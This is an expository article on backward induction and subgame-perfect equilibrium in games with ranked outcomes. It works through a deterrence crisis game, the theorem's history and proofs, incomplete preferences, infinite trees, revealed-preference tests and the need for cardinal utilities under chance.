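# Backward induction and subgame-perfect equilibrium with ranked outcomes

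## Game trees, rankings and reasoning from the end

Backward induction is a way of solving a game in which the players move one after another. The analyst starts with the last choice anyone could face, works out what the player there would pick, then steps back to the choice before it and takes the later pick as given. Repeating this back to the first move gives a full account of how rational players would play. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several parties' choices jointly decide what happens to all of them, so wage negotiations and confrontations between states count as games, as chess does.

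In its simplest setting, backward induction requires the analyst to know only who moves when, what each player can do, and how each player ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst. The analyst doesn't have to assign a number to how bad an outcome such as a war would be.

### Trees and what hangs on their ends

A game tree, or extensive form, is a diagram of who moves when, what each player can choose, and where each sequence of choices ends. It branches from a single point, the root. Each branching point is a decision node, which belongs to one player and has one branch for each action open to that player. A point with no further branches is a terminal node and is assigned an outcome, such as a treaty or a lawsuit. Only one path leads from the root to each node, so a position in the tree also determines the history of play up to that point. A game has perfect information if every player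 who moves knows all the moves made before, which is true of chess but not of poker.

A tree with outcomes at its ends becomes a game only when each player has a ranking of the outcomes. Bonanno (2015), an open-access game theory textbook, calls a tree without these rankings a "frame". In its example, business partners Amy and Beth are splitting up a firm worth $100,000. Amy can offer a 50-50 split or a 70-30 split in her own favour. Beth can accept, or go to court and get $20,000 after legal fees (Amy would get $40,000). If Beth cares only about money, she prefers $30,000 to $20,000, so Amy, expecting her to accept, offers 70-30. But Beth might care enough about fairness to give up $10,000 by rejecting that offer, and if Amy knows this, she offers 50-50. Only Beth's ranking differs between the two cases, since the tree and the dollar amounts are the same. Bonanno thinks it is a common mistake,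 which even game theorists sometimes make, to assume without evidence that players are "selfish and greedy".

The rankings in this example are ordinal. An ordinal ranking lists outcomes in a player's order of preference, without measuring how much better one is than another. It may contain ties, where the player is indifferent between outcomes. Authors often write such rankings as numbers, such as 4 for the best of four outcomes down to 1 for the worst, but only the order of the numbers matters. Gray notes in the lecture slides *Ordinal Utility* that any other assignment that keeps the order gives the same judgments. For example, 100, 3, 2, −7 could replace 4, 3, 2, 1. Adding or averaging these numbers is therefore meaningless.

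Cardinal utilities are numbers whose relative differences carry meaning, so an analyst can compare gambles by their expected value. Suppose someone prefers a concession to the status quo and the status quo to war. This ranking doesn't determine whether they would trade the status quo for a coin toss between a concession and war, because that depends on how much worse war is. Such gambles arise when a game contains chance or players who are unsure about one another. A tree with perfect information and no chance can be analyzed without comparing gambles.

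### A crisis in three moves

The study of deterrence, the attempt to stop an opponent from acting by threatening a response, supplies a small tree that shows nearly everything about the method. Zagare and Kilgour (1993), in *Asymmetric Deterrence*, modelled a challenger who either accepts the status quo or starts a crisis with a defender. Carlson and Dacey (2009), in *The assassin and the donor as third players in the traditional deterrence game*, lay the moves out like this:

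```
Challenger
├── accept ──────────────► STATUS QUO
└── challenge
    └── Defender
        ├── concede ─────► CONCESSION
        └── resist
            └── Challenger
                ├── back down ──► BACK-DOWN
                └── fight ──────► WAR
```

The players rank the four outcomes as follows.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | concession | status quo | back-down | war |
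| Defender | back-down | status quo | concession | war |

Each side most wants the other to give way, but would rather lose the dispute than fight over it. Carlson and Dacey call such players "soft".

Backward induction begins at the bottom of the tree. If play reaches the Challenger's second move, the Challenger chooses between backing down and war. It ranks war last, so it backs down.

The analyst next considers the Defender's choice between conceding and resisting. Resisting leads to a further decision by the Challenger. The result of that decision is already known, so the analyst can replace the last part of the tree with "back-down." The Defender resists because it ranks a back-down by the Challenger first and its own concession third.

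At the opening move, the Challenger can accept the status quo, or it can challenge, meet resistance and back down. It prefers the status quo, so it never challenges, and the crisis does not happen.

The solution used only three comparisons: the Challenger's between back-down and war, the Defender's between back-down and concession, and the Challenger's between status quo and back-down. Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, gives his Defender a slightly different order, with the status quo above the Challenger's back-down, on the view that a satisfied state wants no crisis at all. His solution is the same because the Defender never chooses between those two outcomes. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, solves the game with numbers instead of ranks. His Challenger gets 10 for a concession, 0 for the status quo, −10 for backing down and −12 for war. Changing −12 to −12,000 would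 not change the Challenger's choice at any node.

### Strategies and Nash equilibrium

Comparing this solution with an older, weaker one shows what reasoning from the end adds. The older notion relies on a precise definition of "strategy". A strategy is a full plan that names a choice at every node where the player might have to move, including nodes that the player's own earlier choices in the plan rule out. The Challenger has two decision nodes with two actions at each, and therefore four strategies. The Defender has one node and two strategies.

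One of the Challenger's four strategies is "accept the status quo, but fight if the Defender resists". The second part looks pointless, since a Challenger that accepts never meets resistance. Bonanno suggests that the player might be allowing for slips in carrying out the plan, or writing instructions for an agent who has to be ready for anything, or that the strategy can be read as the Defender's belief about what the Challenger would do. Slantchev gives what is probably the best reason for including the second part. Accepting the status quo is sensible only because of what would follow a challenge, and nobody can check that without writing down how the Challenger would respond to resistance.

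A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. We find the equilibria here by listing the outcome of every pair of strategies and looking for pairs where neither player gains by switching. The letter N marks these pairs.

| Challenger's strategy | Defender concedes | Defender resists |
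|---|---|---|
| Accept; would back down | status quo | status quo (N) |
| Accept; would fight | status quo | status quo (N) |
| Challenge; would back down | concession | back-down |
| Challenge; would fight | concession (N) | war |

The pair at the bottom left, "challenge and fight" against "concede", is a Nash equilibrium because neither side can gain by switching alone. The Challenger is already getting its best outcome. If the Defender switched to resisting, the Challenger would fight, and war is worse for the Defender than conceding. In the two equilibria on the right, the Challenger accepts because challenging a Defender who resists would leave it worse off. The Defender gets the status quo whatever it plans, because it never gets a turn.

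Nash equilibrium is not much use as a forecast here, because it is compatible both with the Defender conceding everything and with the status quo surviving.

### Credible threats and subgame perfection

The equilibrium in which the Defender concedes depends on a threat the Challenger would not carry out. The Defender concedes only because it expects a war if it resists. But if it did resist, the Challenger would have to choose between backing down and war, its own worst outcome, and it would back down. A Defender who knows the Challenger's ranking therefore has no reason to believe the threat.

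A threat is credible if the player making it would prefer to carry it out if the moment came. Nash equilibrium also allows threats that are not credible, because it compares whole plans from the start of the game. If the Defender concedes, play never reaches the node where the Challenger would have to fight, so a bad instruction at that node does not give the Challenger a worse outcome.

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed the remedy, and Apt and Simon (2022) restate his argument carefully in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*. A subgame is the part of a tree that starts at a node and forms a game in its own right. With perfect information, every decision node starts a subgame, so the crisis has three: the whole game, the part from the Defender's move onwards, and the Challenger's last choice. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of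 strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches.

The strategy pair "challenge and fight" against "concede" passes this test in the whole game. It also passes in the subgame that starts with the Defender, because conceding is the best reply to a Challenger that will fight. It fails in the smallest subgame, where only the Challenger chooses, because "fight" leads to war and the Challenger would rather back down. "Accept; would fight" against "resist" fails at the same node, though it leads to the status quo. Bonanno distinguishes the solution, which is the full set of strategies, from the outcome, which is what actually happens. The second pair is a wrong solution that happens to produce the right outcome.

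The only pair left is "accept; would back down" against "resist", which is also what backward induction produced. More generally, backward induction finds the subgame-perfect equilibria of finite games with perfect information, and there is only one if no player is indifferent between any two outcomes.

The same reasoning applies outside military crises. In one of Bonanno's examples, a monopolist earning $5 million a year threatens a price war against any newcomer. A price war would leave both firms with nothing, while sharing the market would bring each of them $2 million. The newcomer could make $1 million in another business. If the newcomer believes the threat and stays out, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But once the newcomer is in, the monopolist must choose between zero and $2 million and will share, so the newcomer should enter.

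Writers on deterrence use "credible" in different senses, so they can seem to disagree about the crisis game when they don't. Zagare calls a player's threat credible if that player prefers conflict to losing. By this standard the soft Defender has no credible threat, and Zagare presents the case as one in which deterrence works without credibility. Slantchev calls the same Defender's threat credible, which fits the definition above. The Defender threatens to resist, and would want to do so because resisting will make the Challenger back down.

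### Swapping the Challenger's two worst outcomes

Now suppose the Challenger would rather fight than back down, perhaps because its government would not survive the humiliation. Its ranking becomes concession, status quo, war, back-down. Carlson and Dacey call this a "hard" Challenger. The tree and the Defender's ranking stay the same.

The Challenger now fights at the last node. The Defender foresees that resisting would lead to war, its worst outcome, so it concedes. The Challenger foresees that a challenge will bring a concession, its best outcome, so it challenges, and the status quo ends without a war.

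The solution is now "challenge and fight" against "concede", the pair that failed before, because the threat to fight has become credible. Only subgame perfection distinguishes the two versions of the game. Slantchev points out that they have the same three Nash equilibria, so an analyst who stopped at Nash equilibrium would conclude that it makes no difference whether the Challenger is bluffing.

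Swapping war and back-down in the Challenger's ranking changes whether the Defender keeps what it has, even though neither outcome occurs in either solution.

The Defender can be hard too, in the sense that it would fight before it would concede. Solving the tree for each combination gives this:

| | Soft Defender | Hard Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Challenger | status quo | status quo |
| Hard Challenger | concession | status quo |

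A hard Challenger facing a hard Defender knows that a challenge will lead to war. It still prefers the status quo to war, so it does not challenge.

War appears nowhere in the table. Slantchev asks his students whether a model of crises in which war has no chance of happening can be reasonable. One way to get war is to change a ranking higher up, as in Zagare's version, where the Challenger prefers even war to the status quo and the Defender would rather fight than concede. The Challenger then challenges, the Defender resists, and they fight, even though both are fully rational and fully informed. The other way is to drop the assumption that the Defender knows which kind of Challenger it faces, but then rankings alone no longer suffice.

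### Finding out a ranking

Forecasters like rankings mainly because they are easier to find out than utilities. An analyst can rank four outcomes by answering a few questions like "would this government rather back down or fight?", and people who know the country can argue about the answers using speeches, past conduct and domestic politics. To assign a utility, the analyst has to answer a question like "what risk of war would this government run to turn the status quo into a concession?", which few officials could answer about their own government. The analyst may not even need the whole ranking, since three comparisons were enough to determine the outcome of the original crisis.

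Even so, *Preference Elicitation in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution*, a thesis on a method of conflict analysis that also uses relative preferences, describes them as "rather difficult to obtain" in practice. The crisis game suggests one reason. Its outcome depended on whether the Challenger preferred war to backing down, but a Challenger that wins a concession never has to show which it would have chosen. A soft Challenger also has an incentive to pose as a hard one, because a Defender that believed the act would concede.

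## What has been proved about trees with ranked outcomes

The crisis game illustrated a general theorem that backward induction finds exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria. The theorem has a short proof. It took about fifty years to reach its present form, and the usual account of where it began is wrong.

### From Zermelo to Selten

Textbooks often trace backward induction to a 1913 paper on chess by the German set theorist Ernst Zermelo. Under the theorem now named after him, there are three possibilities for chess: White has a plan that wins against any defence, Black has such a plan, or each side can guarantee at least a draw. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated the paper into English and found that Zermelo did not reason backward from the end of the game.

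Zermelo wanted to define the value of a chess position without relying on a psychological notion such as the "perfect player". He looked for a set of continuations from a given position that would let White win within some number of moves whatever Black did. If such a set exists, White has a winning position. If not, he looked for continuations that would let White put off losing forever, which amounts to a draw. He was more interested in how long a forced win could take, and he claimed that it never takes more moves than there are possible positions. In a longer win, some position would occur twice, and White could have won sooner by playing the first time as it did the second.

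The Hungarian mathematician Dénes König noticed a gap in this argument in 1927. White can bring its later move forward, but Black need not bring its later replies forward too. Zermelo supplied a new proof in an appendix to König's paper. László Kalmár then showed, in 1928–29, that the original idea of avoiding repetition does work, even in games with infinitely many positions. Kalmár didn't use backward induction either, but he stated the three-way result clearly, and a history of game theory on a UCLA website (2017) credits him with its first proof.

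As far as Schwalbe and Walker could tell, the first proof by backward induction appeared in 1944, in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Kamiński (2017), in *Backward Induction*, finds the reasoning implicit ten years earlier in Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of a leading firm and a follower, and calls von Neumann's version "exceedingly complex". Harold Kuhn simplified it in 1953 and proved that every finite game with perfect information has a Nash equilibrium. Selten defined subgame perfection in 1965, in a German paper about an oligopoly, and returned to the idea in 1975. The equilibria that Kuhn's procedure finds are subgame perfect.

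### The procedure, stated exactly

Take a finite tree with perfect information and no chance nodes. Each player has a ranking that compares any two outcomes, possibly with ties. The ranking is also transitive, so a player who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, ranks x at least as high as z. Apt and Simon write backward induction as a loop, which in words comes to this:

1. Pick a decision node v whose branches all lead to terminal nodes.
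2. Let i be the player who moves at v. Pick a branch whose outcome i ranks at least as high as the outcome of every other branch at v.
3. Record that branch as i's choice at v.
4. Attach its outcome to v and delete everything below v, so that v becomes a terminal node.
5. If the tree still has more than one node, go back to step 1.

Steps 1 and 2 can leave the analyst some freedom. The order of picking nodes in step 1 makes no difference, because separate branches of the tree do not affect each other. The pick in step 2 can matter a great deal when the player is indifferent between two top branches. A run is one complete execution of the loop, including all its picks. Apt and Simon complain that the usual presentations hide this freedom and therefore often leave out the best available theorem, which is that the possible runs produce exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria.

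### Why it is enough to check one change at a time

An obstacle to proving this is that backward induction checks a player's choices one at a time, while a Nash equilibrium has to survive changes to the player's whole plan. Suppose a player moves at node x and again further down, at node y. The analyst settles the choice at y first, then asks only whether a different choice at x would help, given what the player will do at y. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2015), in *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?*, point out that a player might gain nothing by changing either choice alone and still gain by changing both.

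In a finite game with complete rankings, a set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if no player, at any of their nodes, can get a better result from there by changing only the choice at that node and keeping the rest of their strategy. This result is known as the one-shot deviation principle.

One direction is immediate, because if a single change at x helps the player who moves there, the strategies are not a Nash equilibrium in the subgame that starts at x.

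For the other direction, suppose that no single change helps anywhere, but that in some subgame a player i gains from a new plan that changes several choices. Some changed node y has no other changed node below it, so from y onwards the new plan differs from the old one only in the choice at y. Since no single change helps, going back to the old choice at y gives i at least as good a result from there, and if play doesn't reach y, the result stays the same. So i has a plan that still beats the original and contains one change fewer. Repeating this removes every change, and then the original plan would have to be better than itself, which is impossible.

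The argument uses finiteness and transitivity, and both assumptions are necessary. Finiteness ensures that there is a lowest changed node. Transitivity ensures that if the new plan is better than the old one, anything at least as good as the new plan is also better than the old one.

### The equivalence proof

The proof is by induction on the height of the tree, meaning the number of moves on its longest path. In a tree of height 1, one player makes one choice. The runs select that player's top-ranked branches, which are also the subgame-perfect equilibria.

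For a taller tree, assume the theorem holds for all shorter trees. Suppose player i moves at the root, and the root's branches lead to nodes w₁, …, wₖ, each of which starts a shorter tree.

*Every run gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium.* The steps of the run that concern the tree below w₁ form a run on that tree. By assumption, they give a subgame-perfect equilibrium there, and the outcome that the analyst attaches to w₁ is the one play would reach from w₁. The same holds for every other branch. In the last step, the analyst picks for i a branch whose attached outcome i ranks at least as high as that of any other branch. So no single change of choice, at the root or lower down, helps the player who makes it. By the one-shot deviation principle, the strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the whole tree.

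*Every subgame-perfect equilibrium comes from a run.* The parts of any such equilibrium below w₁, …, wₖ are subgame-perfect equilibria of the shorter trees, so by assumption each comes from some run. Carrying out these runs one after another leaves k outcomes beneath the root. The equilibrium's choice at the root must lead to one of i's top-ranked outcomes, or i would gain by switching. Step 2 therefore allows the analyst to pick that choice, which completes the run.

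Kuhn's existence result follows because a complete ranking of finitely many outcomes always has at least one at the top. Step 2 therefore never fails, and every finite game of this kind has a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Games with simultaneous moves may not have one. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Whatever they choose, one of them would rather have chosen differently. If they take turns and the second player sees the first coin, the game has two subgame-perfect equilibria, and the second player wins in both.

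### Only the order of the numbers counts

Suppose an analyst writes each player's ranking as numbers, and a colleague replaces them with other numbers in the same order. For each player and any outcomes x and y, the new number for x is at least as large as the new number for y exactly when the same was true of the original numbers.

The procedure uses the numbers only in step 2, and only to check whether one player ranks one outcome at least as high as another. The result is the same with either set of numbers, so the analyst and the colleague have the same branches to pick from at the first node they treat. If they pick the same branch, they get the same smaller tree, with numbers still in the same order. They therefore have the same options at the next node, and so on up to the root. Every run on one game is thus a run on the other, and by the equivalence theorem, the two games have the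 same subgame-perfect equilibria.

The colleague could stretch one player's numbers and compress another's, because the procedure never compares players with each other. But this must not break any ties or create new ones, even between numbers that are very close. Rounding both 0.4 and 0.3 to zero would make the analyst wrongly treat the player as indifferent between those outcomes.

### Ties and uniqueness

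If no player is indifferent between any two terminal nodes, step 2 always leaves exactly one branch. All runs then record the same choices, so the game has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium. Apt and Simon need only a slightly weaker condition for uniqueness. A player may be indifferent between two terminal nodes, provided that player has no decision to make at any node above both.

*Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria* (Le Roux, 2007) gives a small example of how much a relevant tie can matter. One player, Ann, goes left or right, and then the other, Ben, chooses among the amounts that Ann will receive. Ben gets nothing whatever he chooses, and he cares only about his own payoff.

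```
Ann
├── left
│   └── Ben
│       ├── Ann gets 0
│       └── Ann gets 5
└── right
    └── Ben
        ├── Ann gets 1
        ├── Ann gets 2
        └── Ann gets 3
```

Ben has two options on the left and three on the right, so he has six possible plans, and he is equally happy with all of them. If his plan gives Ann 5 on the left, she goes left. If it gives her 0 there, she goes right and gets 1, 2 or 3. The game therefore has six subgame-perfect equilibria, and Ann can end up with 1, 2, 3 or 5.

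Ann never gets 0 in any of these equilibria, but a forecaster can't rely on that. Each equilibrium assumes that Ann correctly foresees how Ben will break his tie, and she can't work this out from the tree. Le Roux notes that from her side the game reduces to a choice between "either 0 or 5" and "either 1 or 2 or 3", with no probabilities attached. If Ann hopes for 5, she may well go left and get 0, an outcome that occurs in none of the equilibria.

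Other ties have little effect on the result. In the ultimatum game, one player claims a share of 100 units and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. With whole-number claims, the second player is indifferent only when the first claims all 100. Apt and Simon find two subgame-perfect equilibria, whose outcomes differ by one unit. In one, the first player claims 100 and the second accepts every split. In the other, the first player claims 99 because the second would reject a claim of 100.

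Even with ties, each player gets the same payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, provided that whenever a player is indifferent between two of their strategies given what the others do, everyone else is also indifferent between the results. Chess satisfies this condition because two endings that are equally good for White are also equally good for Black. It has an enormous number of terminal nodes and only three results, so there are many ties, but all its subgame-perfect equilibria lead to the same result. This argument doesn't show which result that is.

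### Rankings with gaps and cycles

So far every player has been able to compare any two outcomes, but real rankings may have gaps. A government may care about both territory and trade, and have no settled view on how much trade a given amount of territory is worth. Such a gap differs from a tie, because adding a small sum of money to one side breaks a tie but may leave two hard-to-compare outcomes just as hard to compare.

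Backward induction can fail when a player cannot compare some of the outcomes. Le Roux gives an example with one player and three abstract outcomes, illustrated here with housing. The player prefers a house with a garden to a similar house without one, but cannot compare either with a flat in the city. They can take the house without a garden now, or turn it down and then choose between the flat and the house with a garden.

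Backward induction starts with the last choice, which is between the flat and the garden house. Neither is better, so the flat is an acceptable pick. The first choice is then between the flat and the plain house, and again neither is better, so the plain house is acceptable. The buyer can therefore end up with the plain house, although they prefer the garden house and it was available. They could have got something they prefer only by changing both choices. The one-shot deviation principle rules out this failure when rankings are complete.

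Le Roux repaired the method and found exactly how far it extends. He let each player's preferences be any relation at all between outcomes, with no requirement that it be complete or transitive. A cycle is a chain of preferences that returns to its start, such as preferring y to x, z to y and x to z. For any given set of outcomes and any given preferences over them, these three statements are equivalent:

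- No player's preferences contain a cycle.
- Every finite tree with those outcomes has a Nash equilibrium.
- Every finite tree with those outcomes has a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Le Roux checked the whole proof with Coq, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. Its main ideas are simple. If a player's preferences contain a cycle, give that player a single choice among the outcomes in the cycle. Whatever they pick, they prefer something else on offer, so this tree has no equilibrium. (Other trees might still have one.)

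If no player's preferences contain a cycle, the analyst can extend each player's preferences to a complete strict ranking without reversing any of them. Backward induction on the completed rankings gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Removing the added preferences gives players no new reasons to deviate, so the strategies are still a subgame-perfect equilibrium under the original preferences. Any subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, which completes the proof.

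There are three ways to complete the house buyer's preferences, with the flat ranked first, second or third. If the flat ranks first, the buyer ends up with it. Otherwise, the buyer gets the garden house. All three solutions are equilibria under the original incomplete preferences, and none includes the mistake of taking the plain house.

An analyst with an incomplete ranking should therefore fill the gaps in every consistent way, solve each version and compare the answers, rather than run the procedure with the gaps in place. If the answers are the same, the missing comparison doesn't affect the result. This works particularly well when the player has a strict ranking that the analyst doesn't fully know, because one of the completed versions is then the true one. If the player cannot compare two outcomes, the completed versions can miss some equilibria, because the player might choose the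 first outcome at one node and the second at another, which no single strict ranking would produce.

### Infinite trees

Everything above assumed a finite tree. An infinite tree may have no subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if it is only two moves deep. Apt and Simon (2021) show this in *Well-Founded Extensive Games with Perfect Information* with a version of the ultimatum game in which the first player may claim any amount strictly between 0 and 100, including fractions. The second player always gets something by accepting and nothing by rejecting, so subgame perfection requires them to accept every claim. The first player can then always gain by claiming slightly more, so no claim is best. The game still has Nash equilibria, but they rest on threats that are not credible. In one, the first player claims 60 because the second threatens to reject anything higher. However, if every path ends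 and there are only finitely many outcomes, a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists even when a player has infinitely many moves to choose from.

The one-shot test can fail in trees with endless paths. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger describe two players who take turns to stop or continue and who always receive the same payoff. Stopping at one of the first player's turns gives both a loss. Stopping at one of the second player's turns gives each 1/2 at move 2, 1/4 at move 4 and so on, and never stopping gives each 1. Suppose the first player always continues and the second always stops. At move 2, the second player would lower the payoff from 1/2 to 1/4 by continuing once, but would raise it to 1 by continuing forever. Each choice therefore passes the one-shot test, but the strategies are not an equilibrium. The earlier proof does not apply because it starts from the lowest changed node, and there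 is no such node when infinitely many choices change.

### A tree for every record

The results so far derive solutions from trees and rankings, but an observer of real behaviour has to reason in the opposite direction. Bossert and Sprumont (2013), in *Every Choice Function Is Backwards-Induction Rationalizable*, asked what such an observer could learn from outcomes alone.

In their setting, the observer knows which outcomes are available on each occasion and which one results, but knows nothing about the tree, the players or the rankings. Making an outcome unavailable means pruning every branch that leads only to it. The observer's record is a choice function, which assigns to every set of available outcomes the one that results. A single person with a fixed ranking cannot produce most choice functions. For example, someone who takes Z when X, Y and Z are available should still take Z when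 X or Y is removed.

A group that follows backward induction can do this. The tree below is from Bossert and Sprumont. Letters stand for outcomes and Roman numerals for players, and the relevant part of each player's ranking is in brackets.

```
I  (X > Z > Y)
├── II  (Y > X)
│   ├── X
│   └── Y
└── III  (Y > Z > X)
    ├── IV  (Z > X)
    │   ├── X
    │   └── Z
    └── V  (X > Y)
        ├── X
        └── Y
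```

The table gives what each player would choose for each set of available outcomes. Player I's choice is the final outcome.

| Available | II | IV | V | III | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | Y | Z | X | Z | **Z** |
| X, Y | Y | X | X | X | **X** |
| X, Z | X | Z | X | Z | **X** |
| Y, Z | Y | Z | Y | Y | **Y** |

Z results when all the outcomes are available, but X results when only X and Z remain, and Y results when only Y and Z remain. Each of the five players is consistent, but the group's choices look absurd because removing an outcome changes which outcomes the lower players leave for the higher players to choose between.

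Bossert and Sprumont proved that every choice function on a finite set of outcomes, not only this record, can be produced by backward induction on some finite tree with strict rankings.

Bossert and Sprumont's proof is by induction on the number of exceptional sets, which are the sets where the record departs from a single fixed ranking. If there are none, a tree with one player is enough. Records with one exceptional set need a special construction, which is the laborious part of the proof. For a record with several, they pick two exceptional sets, C and D, and make two new records, one corrected only on C and the other only on D. Each has fewer exceptional sets than the original, so by the induction assumption each comes from some tree. They then join the two trees under a new root, where a new player chooses between them. On any set other than C and D, both trees give the original record's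 answer, so the choice makes no difference. On C, one tree gives the original answer and the other gives the corrected one, and the same is true on D. The new player therefore only needs a ranking that puts the original answer above the corrected one in both cases, and Bossert and Sprumont check that such a ranking always exists.

The construction relies on adding players freely and letting the same outcome appear at several terminal nodes, as X does at three in the tree above. Yongsheng Xu and Lin Zhou had earlier studied trees in which each outcome appears only once, and under that restriction some records are impossible.

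### What a fixed tree rules out

Backward induction has much more testable content if the observer knows the tree. Ray and Zhou (2000), in *Game Theory via Revealed Preferences*, fixed the tree and which player moves at each node, leaving only the players' rankings unknown. The observer sees which terminal node the players reach, and therefore the path they took, in the full tree and in every pruned version of it. Ray and Zhou proved that some set of strict rankings accounts for these observations if and only if the observations meet three conditions.

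The first condition is that no player's revealed preferences form a cycle. When only two terminal nodes remain, the player at the point where their paths split reveals a preference by choosing between them. The second condition is that if play passes through a node on its way to an ending, play that starts at that node must reach the same ending. The third is that the ending play reaches from a node must be chosen over the ending that would have followed each branch the player turned down, when only those two endings remain.

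Their examples use a tree in which the first player stops or continues, and if the first player continues, the second player goes left or right. Suppose the second player goes left when only left and right are available, and the first player stops in the full tree. Then the first player must also stop when right is removed from the tree. If the first player continues instead, no rankings can explain the record. Rankings also cannot explain a record in which the second player goes right when only left and right are available, but the players reach left in the full tree.

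The full tree has three possible results, and each of the three pruned versions with a pair of endings has two, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible records. The three pairwise results can come out in any of eight ways, and each of these determines the result in the full tree, so only eight of the 24 records are compatible with backward induction in this tree. By Bossert and Sprumont's theorem, all 24 are compatible with backward induction in some tree.

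Ray and Snyder's *Observable Implications of Nash and Subgame-Perfect Behavior in Extensive Games* gives conditions that distinguish play that fits subgame perfection, play that fits only Nash equilibrium, and play that fits neither. With the right observations, an experimenter can therefore detect players who give in to threats that are not credible, without knowing anyone's ranking in advance.

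Those observations are hard to get outside a laboratory. Ray and Zhou's theorem requires the same players to face every pruned version of the tree with unchanged preferences. With fewer observations, the three conditions are still necessary but might not be sufficient for a consistent explanation of the record. A historical crisis usually provides only one path through one tree. Backward induction can account for any such path, because an analyst can give every player a ranking with the observed outcome at the top. A single case can therefore test a ranked tree only if someone wrote down both the tree and the rankings without using the outcome.

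## Where rankings are not enough and numbers are needed

In every tree so far, players compared definite outcomes at each choice. If resisting the Challenger might end in either a back-down or a war, the Defender has to compare a concession with a gamble, but its ranking covers only the outcomes, not gambles over them. Such gambles arise from chance events, doubt about what the opponent wants, simultaneous moves and hidden moves.

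### A crisis that can get out of hand

Suppose the Challenger no longer controls what happens after the Defender resists. Its troops are at the border, and a local commander may open fire before the government can recall them. The Challenger's second move becomes a chance node, where the next step is random with stated probabilities.

```
Challenger
├── accept ──────────────► STATUS QUO
└── challenge
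    └── Defender
        ├── concede ─────► CONCESSION
        └── resist
            └── Chance
                ├── probability 1 − p ──► BACK-DOWN
                └── probability p ──────► WAR
```

The Defender still ranks the outcomes in the order back-down, status quo, concession, war. Let their utilities be 1, 0.9, c and 0, where c can be any number between 0 and 0.9. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Resisting therefore gives the Defender an expected utility of (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p, and conceding gives it c, so it resists when 1 − p is greater than c.

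With an even chance of war, the result depends on c:

| p = 0.5 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's utility from resisting | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Defender's utility from conceding | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Defender's plan | resist | concede |
| Challenger's move | accept | challenge |
| Result | status quo | concession |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but the first Defender finds a concession almost as bad as a war, while the second finds it fairly tolerable.

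The Challenger still needs no numbers. It ranks both back-down and war below the status quo, so if it expects resistance, it does better not to challenge, whatever the value of p. If it expects a concession, a challenge brings its best outcome. Rankings alone don't settle the Defender's choice, because one possible result of resisting is better than a concession and the other is worse.

In an example from Bonanno, two people bid for a painting, and each may offer $100 or $200. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid, and a coin toss breaks a tie. One bidder ranks winning at $100 first, winning at $200 second and losing last. She learns that her rival will bid $100. She can bid $200 and win for certain, or bid $100 and rely on the coin toss. Her ranking "is of no help" here, Bonanno writes. If her utilities for the three outcomes are 4, 2 and 1, the coin toss has an expected utility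 of 2.5, so she bids $100. If her utility from winning at $200 is 3, she bids $200.

### Where the utilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive such numbers from a person's choices among gambles. In Bonanno's version, the analyst proceeds like this:

1. Ask the person to rank the outcomes. Give the best one utility 1 and the worst one utility 0.
2. For each outcome in between, offer a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability u and the worst outcome otherwise.
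3. Vary u until the person is indifferent, and use that value of u as the utility of the outcome.

With m outcomes this takes at most m − 1 questions, including the request for a ranking, so the Defender has to answer three. A value of c = 0.2 means the Defender would be indifferent between conceding and a gamble with a 20% chance of a back-down and an 80% chance of war. The Defender therefore resists if 1 − p > c, which means the actual chance of a back-down is higher than the chance that would make it indifferent.

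The method relies on four assumptions, or axioms. The person has a complete and transitive ranking of all gambles, not just of outcomes. Of two gambles between the best and worst outcomes, they prefer the one with the higher chance of the best. For every outcome, some value of u makes them indifferent in step 2. Replacing an outcome in a gamble with something they like equally well leaves them indifferent between the two gambles.

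These axioms justify valuing a gamble by the weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Suppose the Defender has c = 0.2 and faces a 40% chance of the status quo, a 30% chance of a concession and a 30% chance of war. It regards the status quo as equivalent to a 90% chance of a back-down with war otherwise, and a concession as equivalent to a 20% chance of a back-down with war otherwise. Replacing the status quo and the concession with these equivalents leaves only back-down and war as possible outcomes. The chance of a back-down is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.42, which is also the expected utility of the original gamble. The same method reduces any gamble to a chance of a back-down with war otherwise, and the Defender prefers the gamble with the higher chance.

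An analyst can multiply all of one player's utilities by a positive number and add a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, without changing that player's choices between gambles. Any other change to the utilities alters some choice between gambles, even if it keeps the outcomes in the same order. In trees without gambles, any change that keeps the order leaves the player's choices the same.

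A general description such as "cautious" can't replace the numbers. Bonanno describes two people who can choose between $28 for certain and a coin toss that pays $10 or $50. Both are risk-averse, meaning that they would rather have a gamble's average value for certain than the gamble, so both would take $30 over the toss. But with the utility functions Bonanno gives them, one takes the $28 and the other takes the toss.

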